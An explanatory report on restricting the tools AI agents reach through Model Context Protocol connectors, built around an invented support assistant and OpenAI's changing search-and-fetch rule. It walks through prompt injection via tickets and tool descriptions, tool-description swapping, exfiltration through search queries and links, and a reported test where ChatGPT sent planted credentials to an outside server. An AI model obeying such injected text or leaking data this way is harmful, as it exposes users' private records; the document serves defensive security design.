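# Security limits on the tools AI agents may call through connectors to external data

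## How an agent reaches external data and where its tools can be limited

An AI agent is an application in which a language model can write text and call tools, which are functions that other software carries out. Agents reach mailboxes, customer databases and document stores through connectors, which are links to outside services. Companies that run agents, and the platforms they build on, often restrict which tools an agent may call through a connector. In *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, OpenAI asks developers who want to supply data to certain ChatGPT research features to offer two read-only tools, one for searching and one for fetching. Such limits are meant to keep an agent from changing data, leaking it or doing things nobody intended, whether through a model's mistake or an attack.

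Most of this traffic runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets an AI application list and call tools offered by an outside server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched it in November 2024. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. Automated builds inflate such counts, so the figure is a poor guide to how many agents access private data. But the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), also calls MCP the de facto standard and says its adoption has outpaced its security model.

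### Host, server and model

The host is the AI application that runs the model, holds the connections and controls which tools the model sees. Claude Desktop and the code editor Visual Studio Code are both hosts. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent and carries out its calls. It may run on the user's machine or on another company's computers. The host creates a separate client for each server to manage that connection. The client can be treated as part of the host when setting limits.

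The model produces text, and the host turns some of that text into requests to servers. Because the model never contacts a server directly, an agent's tools can be limited without changing the model.

### An invented support assistant

The running example is a made-up company that runs a support assistant for its staff. The assistant has eight tools, which cover a ticket system, a customer database and the web.

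| Tool | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| search_tickets | read | finds tickets that match a query |
| read_ticket | read | returns the text of one ticket |
| reply_to_ticket | write | sends a message to the person who opened the ticket |
| close_ticket | write | marks a ticket as resolved |
| search_customers | read | finds customer records that match a query |
| read_customer | read | returns one customer record |
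| update_customer | write | changes a customer record |
| web_search | read | sends a query to a search provider and returns the results |

Anyone can submit a ticket. Customer records are private.

A read tool should only return data, while a write tool creates, changes, sends or deletes something. By this definition, reply_to_ticket is a write tool because it sends a message, even though it alters no record. web_search is a read tool, although its query leaves the company. The distinction covers a tool's effects but not who sees the data the agent includes in the call. A server can label a tool read-only with a tool annotation, but the protocol does not guarantee that the tool only reads.

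### One request, step by step

Suppose a support worker asks the assistant whether the customer who opened ticket 4127 has changed address. The host first sends each server a tools/list request to find out which tools exist. In the Model Context Protocol project's *Architecture overview*, each entry in the reply has a name, a display title, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry. It can keep a copy for a while (five minutes in the project's sample) instead of requesting the lists again at every turn.

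Next the host adds these definitions to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The context also contains the host's standing instructions, the worker's question and the conversation so far. Agent-building frameworks insert the tool descriptions verbatim, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), and MCP does not limit their length or content.

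The model then picks a tool based on its description and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and a set of arguments, in this case read_ticket and the number 4127. The host intercepts the call, finds the server that offers the tool and forwards the request. The host can also require a person to approve the call before the server carries it out. OpenAI requires this approval by default for developers who connect MCP servers through its API, but lets them switch it off for some or all tools.

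The server executes the call and returns a result, often plain text, which the host adds to the context. The model might then call search_customers with the name it found in the ticket, and read_customer with the matching record's number, before it writes an answer. The agent makes three calls in all to answer the worker's one question, and with approvals off, the worker may not notice any of them.

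### What the server's operator learns

Whoever runs a server can read and keep the arguments sent to it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the context it needs. This principle applies to the context the host passes on, but it can't cover what the model writes into an argument, which may draw on anything in the model's context, including results from a different server.

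A server's developer can therefore collect more data by adding parameters for it to a tool. OpenAI gives the example of a flight-booking server whose schedule lookup tool has parameters for a summary of the conversation, the user's annual income and the user's home address. The tool only reads, and its developer may have no malicious intent and think it reasonable to collect data that the user would rather not share. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification recommends that hosts show users the arguments before sending them, to prevent deliberate and accidental leaks. In the support assistant, the company that provides web_search receives every query word for word, including any customer's name that the model puts in it.

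### Prompt injection through results and descriptions

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the model reads so that it will act against its user's wishes. A common aim is exfiltration, or sending private data to someone who should not have it.

The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and data as text in the same context. A conventional program follows its code whatever a customer types into a form, but in an MCP agent the model chooses the next tool based on what it has read. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that anyone who can write into a field the model reads can therefore influence that choice without changing any code.

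Tool results are one such field. Anyone can submit a ticket, so anyone can put text into what read_ticket returns, even if the ticket server works correctly and its operator is honest. OpenAI uses a customer-support server as an example to warn that trusting the developer doesn't make a server safe, because a user would have to trust all the content the agent can reach through it. If an injection in a ticket succeeded, the model might look up another customer's record and put the address from it into a web_search query, which would send the address outside the company using only read tools.

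Tool descriptions carry the same risk, but the server's operator writes them, not a member of the public. A description enters the context when the host lists the tools, so it can steer the model even if the model never calls that tool. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* identifies individual parameter descriptions as a separate attack route, since the model reads them while composing arguments.

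The NSA describes a demonstration of an attack through tool descriptions, in which researchers connected one client to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or asking for approval. That server had presented a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after its second use. A review at installation would have missed the change, but comparing every new description with the reviewed copy would have caught it. The comparison doesn't help if the original description deceives the reviewer. MCP doesn't require servers to sign their tool lists or fix them to a version, as *MCPThreatHive* notes, so a company that wants the comparison has to arrange it on the host's side.

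### Platform connectors and third-party servers

How much the description and argument channels matter depends on who runs the server. Some platforms supply their own connectors. OpenAI has built-in connectors for eight services, including Gmail, Dropbox and Microsoft Teams. It lists 42 tools for them, all of which only look up or return data, according to their descriptions. A company that uses these connectors gets its tool descriptions and parameters from a platform it already relies on.

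OpenAI has not verified third-party servers and warns that they may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly. It advises developers to prefer a server hosted by the provider of the service itself, such as the payment company Stripe's server for Stripe, over one from an intermediary that forwards requests and so also handles the data. OpenAI has deprecated its built-in connectors for models released after 1 September 2026, so developers using those models must connect to an MCP server, either one on the public internet or a private one through a tunnel.

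None of this helps with results. A Gmail connector built by OpenAI itself still returns whatever strangers have sent to the mailbox.

### Four places for a limit

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves limiting tools to the people who build with it. Its *Specification* (2025) requires hosts to get the user's consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where developers place their defences, finds that they usually propose each defence in isolation and apply it unevenly across the components. If the company decides that the support assistant must never change customer records, for example, it could apply that rule in several places.

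It could put the rule in an instruction to the model. The assistant's standing instructions would then forbid changes to customer records, but update_customer would remain in the tool list, the model could still write the call, and the host would still forward it. The rule holds only as long as the model follows it, and a prompt injection is an attempt to make the model stop. This is by far the weakest of the four places to put the rule. Instructions are still useful where software can't easily check the distinction, for example when a reply should leave a delicate question to a human colleague.

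The company could instead leave update_customer out of the host's tool list. OpenAI offers developers a parameter for this, allowed_tools, which takes an allowlist, a list of the only tools the host should import. The definition of update_customer then never enters the context. If an injection still gets the model to write the call, a host that also checks outgoing calls against the list can refuse to forward it. None of this requires help from the server's operator. However, the list filters tools by name, and the operator can change what an allowed tool does without renaming it. The list also applies to only one host, so a second application connected to the same server would still have update_customer.

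A rule in the server applies to every host that connects to it. The server's developer can remove update_customer, or keep it and reject calls from this assistant. A server can also apply finer rules than a list of tool names allows, such as returning a customer's record only while that customer has an open ticket. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls. But according to the NSA, many implementations omit authentication, and those that have it often don't separate permission to read from permission to create, update and delete. When the server belongs to a third party, the company also depends on that party to write the rule and keep it in place.

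The last place to set limits is the access token, the credential that a connector presents to enter a service on a user's behalf. Its permissions, called scopes in the OAuth standard, can allow the connector to read customer records but not change them. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules (2026), the MCP server accepts such tokens from the host. If the server is separate from the database behind it, it may need another credential to enter the database, and the company has to limit that one too. Tokens can also affect which tools a server lists. Since the July 2026 revision, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server may no longer offer different tools to different connections, but it may still list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

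A token restricts an agent's tools only as much as the permissions chosen for it, and broad permissions are the easiest to grant. The NSA describes how users of an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, granted it blanket access to act on their behalf. Its tools could then read and write across private and public repositories, which let malicious or compromised tools copy material from private repositories into public ones. If the token had covered only the repositories the task needed, GitHub would have blocked access to the others, even if a prompt injection had manipulated the model.

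## Deciding what the limit must prevent

Before choosing where to put a limit, the company has to decide which harms the limit should prevent and how much it can rely on the model to prevent them. Model and browser makers say they can't promise that models will reliably ignore planted instructions, so tool limits have to guard against those instructions as well as against mistakes and dishonest servers.

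### Why the model's own judgement isn't enough

Google (2026) describes the problem in its Chrome guidance on WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the user's browser. The agent may work in a session where the user is already logged in, so a hijacked agent can act with the user's access. Because the model receives instructions and data as one text, the host can label part of it as untrusted but can't force the model to respect the label. Models are also probabilistic, and Google concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

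Computing has had similar trouble before. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that conventional computers keep code and data in the same memory, which can let programs modify themselves or each other. They also trace injection attacks on websites to a similar mixing of code and data.

Google recommends two kinds of defence. Deterministic defences, such as restricting which websites the agent may interact with, work the same way whatever the model has read. Probabilistic defences try to make the model, or a second model, detect the attack. One is spotlighting, in which the host wraps or encodes untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. Another is a classifier, such as Google's Model Armor, that scans content for injected instructions before it reaches the agent.

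Probabilistic defences have done badly against persistent attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and 13 co-authors, tested 12 published defences with attacks that were adjusted after each failure. These adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, according to the software developer Simon Willison's summary in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Against spotlighting, fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time and adaptive ones 99%. Against Model Armor, the figures were 0% and 90%. The results show that a good score against fixed attacks proves little, but the tests date from October 2025 and don't measure current models or filters.

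An attacker whose first ticket fails to hijack the support assistant can submit another. A filter that catches 95% of injections still lets through one in twenty on average. The company should therefore choose its tool limits assuming that an injection will eventually succeed.

### Least privilege

The usual starting point is the principle of least privilege, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out for operating systems and other shared computers. The principle is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Applying it doesn't require knowing how a program will fail, because a program can't do damage with privileges it lacks.

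MCP tools often have more permission than they need, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems. One example is a tool for summarising email that can also delete and send messages. When a host loads several tools together, an attacker who manipulates the agent gains their combined abilities. In the support assistant, a ticket read through read_ticket could therefore lead to calls to any of the eight tools.

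Least privilege applies to data as well as tools. Zhang and colleagues propose creating a temporary agent for each task, giving it only the information that task requires, and discarding the agent afterwards. An agent answering a question about ticket 4127 would get one customer's record and could not look up the others.

A tool list can't express every limit the company might want. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that pays approved invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody had asked the agent to make. Removing the payment tool would prevent the renewal, but the agent could no longer pay invoices.

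### What removing the write tools changes

The simplest way to apply least privilege to the support assistant is to remove reply_to_ticket, close_ticket and update_customer. OpenAI's MCP documentation for developers lists six risks from prompt injection and separately warns about the model's own mistakes. Together, these make a useful checklist for this limit. For now, we assume that the five remaining tools are in fact read-only.

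The first risk in the table is that an attacker plants instructions in data that a trusted server returns. Removing the write tools doesn't remove this risk, because the ticket still reaches the model through read_ticket. OpenAI advises against using any server that could contain untrusted user input. That advice is impractical for the support assistant, which has to read tickets from strangers.

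If a server requests more data than its tools need, the limit removes excessive parameters from only the three write tools. Someone still has to review the other five tools, and OpenAI recommends doing so at installation.

An injection can arrive through one connector and steal data through another. In OpenAI's example, an attacker sends an employee an email that tricks ChatGPT into reading an internal tool and passing on what it finds. Everything in the internal tool may be trustworthy, so a review of that tool alone would find nothing wrong. The limit helps here because reply_to_ticket was the most direct way to send customer data to whoever submitted the ticket, but web_search can still be used to send data outside the company.

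OpenAI lists leaks through write calls as a separate risk and defines them broadly, since any write may reveal something if an attacker can observe any of its effects. A reply to a ticket is the obvious example. If customers can view their own records online, update_customer could leak another person's address by copying it into the attacker's record. Even close_ticket could reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about private data, because whoever opened the ticket can see whether it is closed. Removing the three tools stops all of these leaks.

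It doesn't stop the operator of a malicious server from stealing data simply by logging the arguments of read calls. OpenAI considers this risk likely minimal if the developer labels tools correctly and doesn't want to steal data. For the support assistant, the risk depends mostly on how far the company trusts its search provider.

The last row covers harmful writes, in which an injection gets the agent to change or delete something its user didn't intend it to. If the agent has no write tool, a malicious ticket can't get it to alter a customer record, however convincing the ticket's text.

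The assistant can also make mistakes without an attacker. It might find two customers with the same name and update the wrong one. Removing update_customer prevents that edit, but the model can still read the wrong record and give the worker the wrong address. OpenAI's table has no row for a misleading answer, so the table below adds one.

| Risk | Example in the support assistant | After removing the write tools |
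|---|---|---|
| Injected content in trusted data | A ticket contains instructions to look up other customers | Remains |
| Excessive parameters | web_search has a parameter for a summary of the conversation | Remains for the five read tools |
| Theft through another connector | An injected ticket leads the model to take data from customer records | Reduced, because web_search is still a way out |
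| Leak through a write call | reply_to_ticket sends a customer's address to the attacker | Stopped |
| Leak through a read call | A malicious search provider logs an address in a query | Remains |
| Harmful write | An injected ticket triggers a change to a customer record | Stopped |
| Mistake when writing | The model updates the wrong customer of the same name | Stopped |
| Misleading answer | The worker receives a false address and acts on it | Remains |

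### Changed data, leaked data and misleading answers

A read-only limit stops the agent from changing the connected data. It does not keep that data secret or ensure that the agent's answer is true.

The distinction between changing data and leaking it is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes permission to read from permission to write, and defines confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it can't release the data. A read-only limit withholds permission to write but provides no confinement. Companion guidance from Google (2026) for developers of WebMCP tools gives the example of a tool that returns a user's favourite products. The tool changes nothing but reveals something about the user, so Google recommends exposing it only to websites with which the developer would share that data directly.

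Misleading answers can cause harm without any further tool call. Suppose a stranger submits a ticket in a customer's name and claims that the customer has moved. A support worker asks the assistant for the new address and types the false one into the database. The record is now wrong even though the assistant had no write tool. The stranger can do this without a prompt injection, but an injection could make the attack worse by getting the model to leave out signs that the ticket is suspicious.

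Companies that build agents know about this kind of attack but tend to rank it below theft. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey says an attacker's aim may be as simple as biasing an agent's opinion while shopping. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes of prompt injection. That ranking is reasonable for a product recommendation, but if the company ships goods to the false address, the loss may be as large as if the agent had changed the record itself. The worker at least has a chance to check the claim first, which an automatic write would not allow.

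### The lethal trifecta

For leaks, the combination of tools matters more than any one of them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate outward that could carry the data to the attacker.

Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as an outward channel, even one that loads an image or provides a link for the user to click. He lists 14 cases of this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel, which did not require making the model immune to injection.

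Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its job needs, but the job may need tools that together give the agent all three abilities in the trifecta. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project concludes that risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. Whether a tool for searching email is safe therefore depends on what else the agent can call. In a demonstration the project cites, researchers combined a malicious calendar event with a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The calendar server supplied the injected text, and the code tool gave the attack a way to send data out.

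The support assistant has all three parts of the trifecta even without its write tools. Strangers write the tickets that read_ticket returns, and web_search can bring in text from pages anyone could have published. The search_customers and read_customer tools supply private data. Because web_search also sends queries outside the company, it accounts for two of the three parts.

Putting an address in a search query discloses it to the search provider, which shouldn't have it. If the provider is honest, this isn't yet theft, because the attacker still needs to see the query or find another channel. The assistant's answer could provide one if the host displays links or loads images, because a URL can contain private data. Researchers have demonstrated leaks through read-only tools, so the company can't dismiss this as theoretical.

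### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's rule builds on it to cover harmful changes as well. It gives an agent three possible properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. If a task requires all three and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, the agent needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

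The original support assistant has all three properties. The version without write tools does too, because web_search communicates externally. Removing web_search as well would leave only A and B, as long as the host doesn't allow data to be sent out through links or images.

The company could also keep web_search and restrict when the assistant uses it. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet first and then access internal systems, as long as it permanently loses its outward channel when it switches. The assistant could therefore search the web at the start of a session and lose web_search before it opens any customer record. Injected text from a web page would stay in the assistant's context and could still distort its answer, but the assistant could no longer send a record out in a query.

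Another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant, fits less well. The assistant has access to private data and reads the web, but it may open only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has composed. This keeps the model from hiding data in a web address. The same limit can't be applied to search queries, because the model has to compose them.

How many properties an agent has depends partly on what counts as sensitive. Meta's diagram originally labelled the combination of A and C as safe. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading,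 the support assistant would still have B if it lost access to the customer database but kept reply_to_ticket, since an attacker could use that tool to send messages in the company's name.

Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. An assistant that satisfies the rule by having only A and B could still have access to far more customer records than it needs.

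### How far a read-only limit bounds the damage

Even if the stripped assistant still fails both tests, removing the write tools limits the worst damage it can do. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) makes a version of this argument. Its system checks an agent's tool calls against a plan for the task but lets some reads skip those checks, because an injected read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something.

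The paper applies this to the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. It classifies 44 as local reads, 24 as writes or outward actions and one as an external read. The external read opens web pages, and the system still checks it because a page's address can carry data out. By the same classification, the support assistant has four local reads, three writes and one external read, web_search. The argument therefore supports a limit that removes or controls web_search along with the write tools. It doesn't show that every tool called a read is harmless, and it doesn't address misleading answers, where the harm comes from what the user does next.

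OpenAI's enterprise guide defines the maximum completed effect as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The two versions of the assistant differ on this measure. With all eight tools and no approvals, one injected ticket could make the assistant alter records and message customers before anyone makes a decision. With only the five read tools, the assistant could leak the records it can read, or give a false answer that a worker would still have to act on.

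Whether a read-only limit prevents the worst outcome depends on the data. The company can often restore an altered customer record from a backup, but OpenAI notes that disclosure cannot always be undone. For a database of home addresses, disclosure may be the more serious harm, and it can still happen under a read-only limit. The limit is much more useful for a payment system, where a single write can send money away. It can also prevent some leaks. In an attack on GitHub's MCP server that Willison describes, private data leaked through a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository. Creating a pull request is a write action, so a read-only limit would have blocked that route.

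To reduce the remaining damage, the company also has to limit what the assistant can read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Even if the agent needs approval to send a response, it can still read sensitive records, and those records could leave by another permitted path, so OpenAI recommends limiting both its data access and its external actions. If read_customer and search_customers returned only the record of the customer named in the current ticket, a successful injection could expose that customer's address but not the whole database.

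## The search-and-fetch rule: what it requires and how it has changed

The best-known limit on connected tools is OpenAI's search-and-fetch rule for ChatGPT. It required a server to offer a read-only search tool and a read-only fetch tool, and at first it allowed no other tools. OpenAI has since dropped the rule for ordinary chats, but a version of it still applies to two features, deep research and company knowledge. Deep research works through many sources, sometimes for tens of minutes, and writes a report with citations. Company knowledge answers questions from an organisation's connected apps.

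### What the two tools take and return

In its guide for developers, OpenAI fixes the input and output of both tools.

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| search | query, a single string | results, a list in which each item has an id, a title and a url |
| fetch | id, a string taken from a search result | one document, with its id, title, text and url, and optionally some metadata |

The model writes a query, reads the titles that come back and fetches the documents that look useful. If a server leaves out a result's url, ChatGPT can still use the result but won't cite it.

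Suppose the invented company wants deep research to study last year's complaints. Its ticket server already has search_tickets and read_ticket, which would become search and fetch with little work. The customer database would take more work, because every record has to become a document with a title and a web address. The three write tools have no equivalent, so the company would lose them. The deep research models could still search the web, which they can do by default. The company would end up with roughly the same read-only assistant as when it removed the write tools.

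If search accepts only a query and fetch accepts only an id, a server also can't add parameters for the user's income or home address. A ban on write tools alone wouldn't prevent that. The server's operator can still ask for such data in text. In a separate guide to its deep research models, OpenAI warns that an untrusted server could return no results, along with instructions for the model to put customer information in its next query.

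The rule also excludes many harmless read-only tools. Tools that count open tickets or list those submitted between two dates change no data, but they don't fit the search or fetch schema. The model has to describe the dates in its query and rely on the server to interpret them, or fetch the tickets one by one and count them itself.

The rule doesn't limit what the query contains, so a query can still carry a customer's address to the server's operator. OpenAI's own sample server logs every query. That is normal practice, but it means an operator who wanted to collect private data would hardly have to change the code. The id is not much more restricted, because although it should come from a search result, the sample server accepts any non-empty string and passes it to the document store.

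A tool's schema also doesn't determine what the tool does. A server could accept a query in the required format and delete a record in response. In *How to set up a remote MCP server*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported that the search and fetch tools had to be present with the correct schema but could be mock implementations. If that is right, ChatGPT checked the tools' form but not their behaviour.

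### From two tools to any tool

OpenAI first presented custom servers as a way to supply data to its deep research feature. In its undated *MCP connector interest form*, the company invited developers to build "search connectors" for deep research and promised to support other uses later.

The restriction never covered all of OpenAI's products. In May 2025, OpenAI added MCP support to its Responses API, which developers use to build applications on its models (VentureBeat, 2025). The deep research models needed the two-tool interface there too, but OpenAI advised developers who wanted other tools to use its general model o3 instead.

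ChatGPT enforced the rule strictly in mid-2025. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how ChatGPT rejected the author's first custom connector with a notice about violated guidelines. The author concluded that ChatGPT accepted only servers that implemented exactly search and fetch.

Few customers could try it. Plus subscribers had no access at first, according to posts in *How to set up a remote MCP server*, and one poster wrote that only administrators could add a server on Team accounts. Another user, in *MCP server support limited to deep research only*, connected a server and found that it worked in deep research but not in ChatGPT's ordinary search.

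In September 2025 OpenAI launched developer mode, a setting that lets ChatGPT use any tool a server offers, including write tools. It opened first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has launched Developer Mode for ChatGPT*. Auth0, which sells login software, welcomed the change and published a setup guide. OpenAI called the mode "powerful but dangerous" and meant it for developers who know how to configure and test connectors safely. OpenAI named prompt injection, mistaken writes that destroy data and malicious servers as the main dangers, and by default the mode required a person to confirm each write.

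After the launch, users in the forum thread *MCP server tools now in ChatGPT* reported that their servers had gone back to search and fetch only, and asked whether OpenAI had done this on purpose. Losing write tools is a nuisance for a company that depends on them, but it would matter more for security if a platform made write tools available without the company noticing.

At some point ChatGPT also seems to have stopped rejecting servers with extra tools and started hiding those tools from the model instead. A developer in *ChatGPT only uses search tool in MCP server* connected a server with search, fetch and several other tools but could not get ChatGPT to use the others. They appeared only after the developer switched to a Plus account with developer mode. Another developer saw in the browser's network traffic that ChatGPT had retrieved the complete list of tools all along.

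Hiding tools is more convenient than rejecting the server, because a developer can run one server for several hosts and let each host filter the list. But a connected server may then contain write tools. Under the mid-2025 rule, if ChatGPT accepted a connector, a reviewer could infer that its server declared no write tools. Once ChatGPT accepted servers with other tools, the reviewer had to check the server's full list and which tools each host allowed.

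Business customers got access next. In October, InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) described read and write connectors as a feature developers had long requested. OpenAI's beta-period help page, *Developer mode, apps and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT*, lists the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans as receiving write actions. These plans matter most for a company like the one in the example, whose assistant works on shared records rather than one person's files.

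OpenAI also changed the models. ChatGPT's deep research originally ran on versions of o3 and o4-mini, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reports that it switched to a newer general model. Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release notes, dates that update to 10 February 2026 and mentions a larger collection of connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI shut down the two deep research models in the API on 23 July 2026 and recommends a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to replace both.

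### What applies in late 2026

OpenAI says on its current help page, *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, that a connected server does not need search and fetch tools. Which tools ChatGPT may call now depends on the feature and the plan.

| Where ChatGPT uses the server | Tools the server should offer | Tools ChatGPT may call |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research | search and fetch | read tools only |
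| Company knowledge | search and fetch | these two and other tools marked read-only |
| Ordinary chats on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | no particular tools | read and write tools, within the workspace's settings |
| Ordinary chats on Plus and Pro plans | no particular tools | unclear, because OpenAI's pages conflict |

The conflict in the last row concerns write tools. OpenAI's help page limits full MCP support to Business, Enterprise and Edu, and gives Pro users only read and fetch permissions. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* lists Plus and Pro among the eligible plans and describes the mode as giving access to all tools, read and write. One page may be out of date. Anyone who relies on a personal plan being read-only should test the plan with a harmless write tool.

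OpenAI's pages also leave some doubt about whether deep research would call a read tool other than search and fetch, such as one that counts tickets. The developer guide specifies exactly those two tools. The user guide, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes the feature more broadly as using the available read actions of connected apps and never their write actions. A server with search and fetch satisfies both descriptions.

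For company knowledge, a developer has to implement the standard inputs for search and fetch, but OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* allows other tools if the developer marks them with the annotation readOnlyHint. A developer could therefore restore the counting tool by labeling it correctly.

At launch, company knowledge also prevented ChatGPT from searching the web while it was switched on, according to OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*. This limit applied regardless of the connected server, and it closed a channel for sending data out that the search-and-fetch rule does not restrict. However, users could switch company knowledge off and continue the same conversation. Any customer record that ChatGPT had already read would then still be in the context when web search became available again. OpenAI announced at the same time that it planned to combine company knowledge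 with ChatGPT's other abilities.

For the support assistant, this means the company can connect one server with all its ticket tools and still get read-only behaviour in deep research. But a worker who opens an ordinary chat with the same server on a Business plan may have access to reply_to_ticket and close_ticket. A company that wants the assistant to be read-only everywhere can no longer rely on OpenAI's rule for that.

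### The reasons OpenAI gives

OpenAI's guide to the deep research models gives a technical reason for the two tools. OpenAI had optimised the models to call data sources through a search and fetch interface, and they didn't support servers without one. This is a sensible reason to require a particular pair of schemas, since a model trained on one lookup interface will probably use it more reliably than a different interface for every server.

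It explains less about the current rule, because the two models the guide names are gone and ChatGPT's deep research now runs on OpenAI's latest models, which can use other tools in ordinary chats. Deep research still excludes write actions. OpenAI's help pages state this limit without giving a reason. OpenAI may have kept it because research doesn't need to change anything, or because nobody confirms each step of a long run.

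Developers who connected an MCP server to OpenAI's deep research models had to set its approval requirement to "never". OpenAI argued that human review would add less value because search and fetch are both read-only. It also said that the models did not support such reviews at the time.

Whether the argument works depends on what the approval is for. If it is meant to stop the agent from changing or deleting something, a reviewer has little to catch when a tool really only reads. For example, one of the tickets in Embrace The Red's test still held an old injection written to test a different agent. After reading it, ChatGPT seemed to start looking for a Slack tool to post a message with. An agent with only search and fetch tools cannot post a message, whether or not a person is watching. The blog post credits OpenAI's rule with keeping tools that manipulate or delete data away from the agent.

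But an approval can also stop a disclosure, and for that purpose read calls deserve as much review as writes. In the same test, ChatGPT took a service's name and its credentials from separate tickets and sent both in a single query to the author's own server. A person who saw that query before ChatGPT sent it could have refused. The author had planted instructions to make such a leak more likely, so the test doesn't show how often it would happen by accident, but it does show that a call can match the search schema and still send a password to an outside party.

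OpenAI's advice elsewhere supports the same objection. In its deep research guide, OpenAI links its API's default of requiring approvals to the data a server may request. In its general guide to connecting servers, it skips approvals for a server that only searches public documentation but recommends them when a developer shares sensitive data. The two cases differ in how sensitive the data is, and both could involve only reads. OpenAI also tells users that ChatGPT may ask for approval before it reads information from a connected app.

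However, a deep research run can involve many calls, and a worker who has to confirm each one may soon stop reading them. OpenAI offers developers other controls, including a maximum number of tool calls per run and a log of what the model sent. In ChatGPT, the user can edit the research plan before the run starts, follow its progress and interrupt it.

These controls are useful, but they don't reliably prevent a first leak. The research plan describes what ChatGPT will look for, but the user approves it before ChatGPT has read any ticket that might contain an injection. A log records a leaked address only after the server's operator has it. An attentive user might interrupt after the first suspicious query and prevent a second, but one query is enough to leak a password or home address.

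So OpenAI's inference holds for changes to data, provided the tools work as described, but not for leaks. The company could reasonably run deep research without approvals on a server that it operates itself and that holds nothing confidential. Skipping approvals is harder to justify if the server holds customer records, particularly if the same run can search the web or query somebody else's server.

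### What developers objected to

Many developers disliked the rule. One wrote in *How to set up a remote MCP server* that requiring search and fetch "breaks the whole point of building a mcp server". Another pointed out that MCP already specifies how a host gets a server's list of tools, and that ChatGPT requested this list but ignored every tool except search and fetch.

Under the original rule, ChatGPT could only search and read what was in a ticket system, calendar or payment service. A support worker could ask whether a customer had moved, but the assistant could not correct the record, close the ticket or write to the customer. Those steps may be the main reason a support company wants an assistant. They hardly matter for a research report, so the rule suited deep research much better than it suited ChatGPT as a whole.

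Some of the anger was about faults in the product. Developers reported error messages for servers that did follow the specification. One got a server accepted only after copying OpenAI's tool definitions almost exactly, and then found that deep research couldn't use its results. Embrace The Red also pointed out that OpenAI's demonstration connector didn't match the schema in OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI could have fixed all this without allowing more tools. People tend to visit a support forum when something has gone wrong, so the thread doesn't show how many developers were content with two tools.

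Several posters compared ChatGPT with Claude. One remarked that Anthropic gave custom connectors even to free users, while OpenAI withheld them from Plus subscribers. Another was considering moving a whole team to Claude unless OpenAI soon allowed more than search and fetch. These are customers' impressions from 2025 of availability and convenience, not of the safety of either company's connectors. They do suggest that a platform risks losing customers if it imposes a strict limit and a competitor doesn't. OpenAI opened developer mode within months, although the thread contains no evidence that the complaints were the cause.

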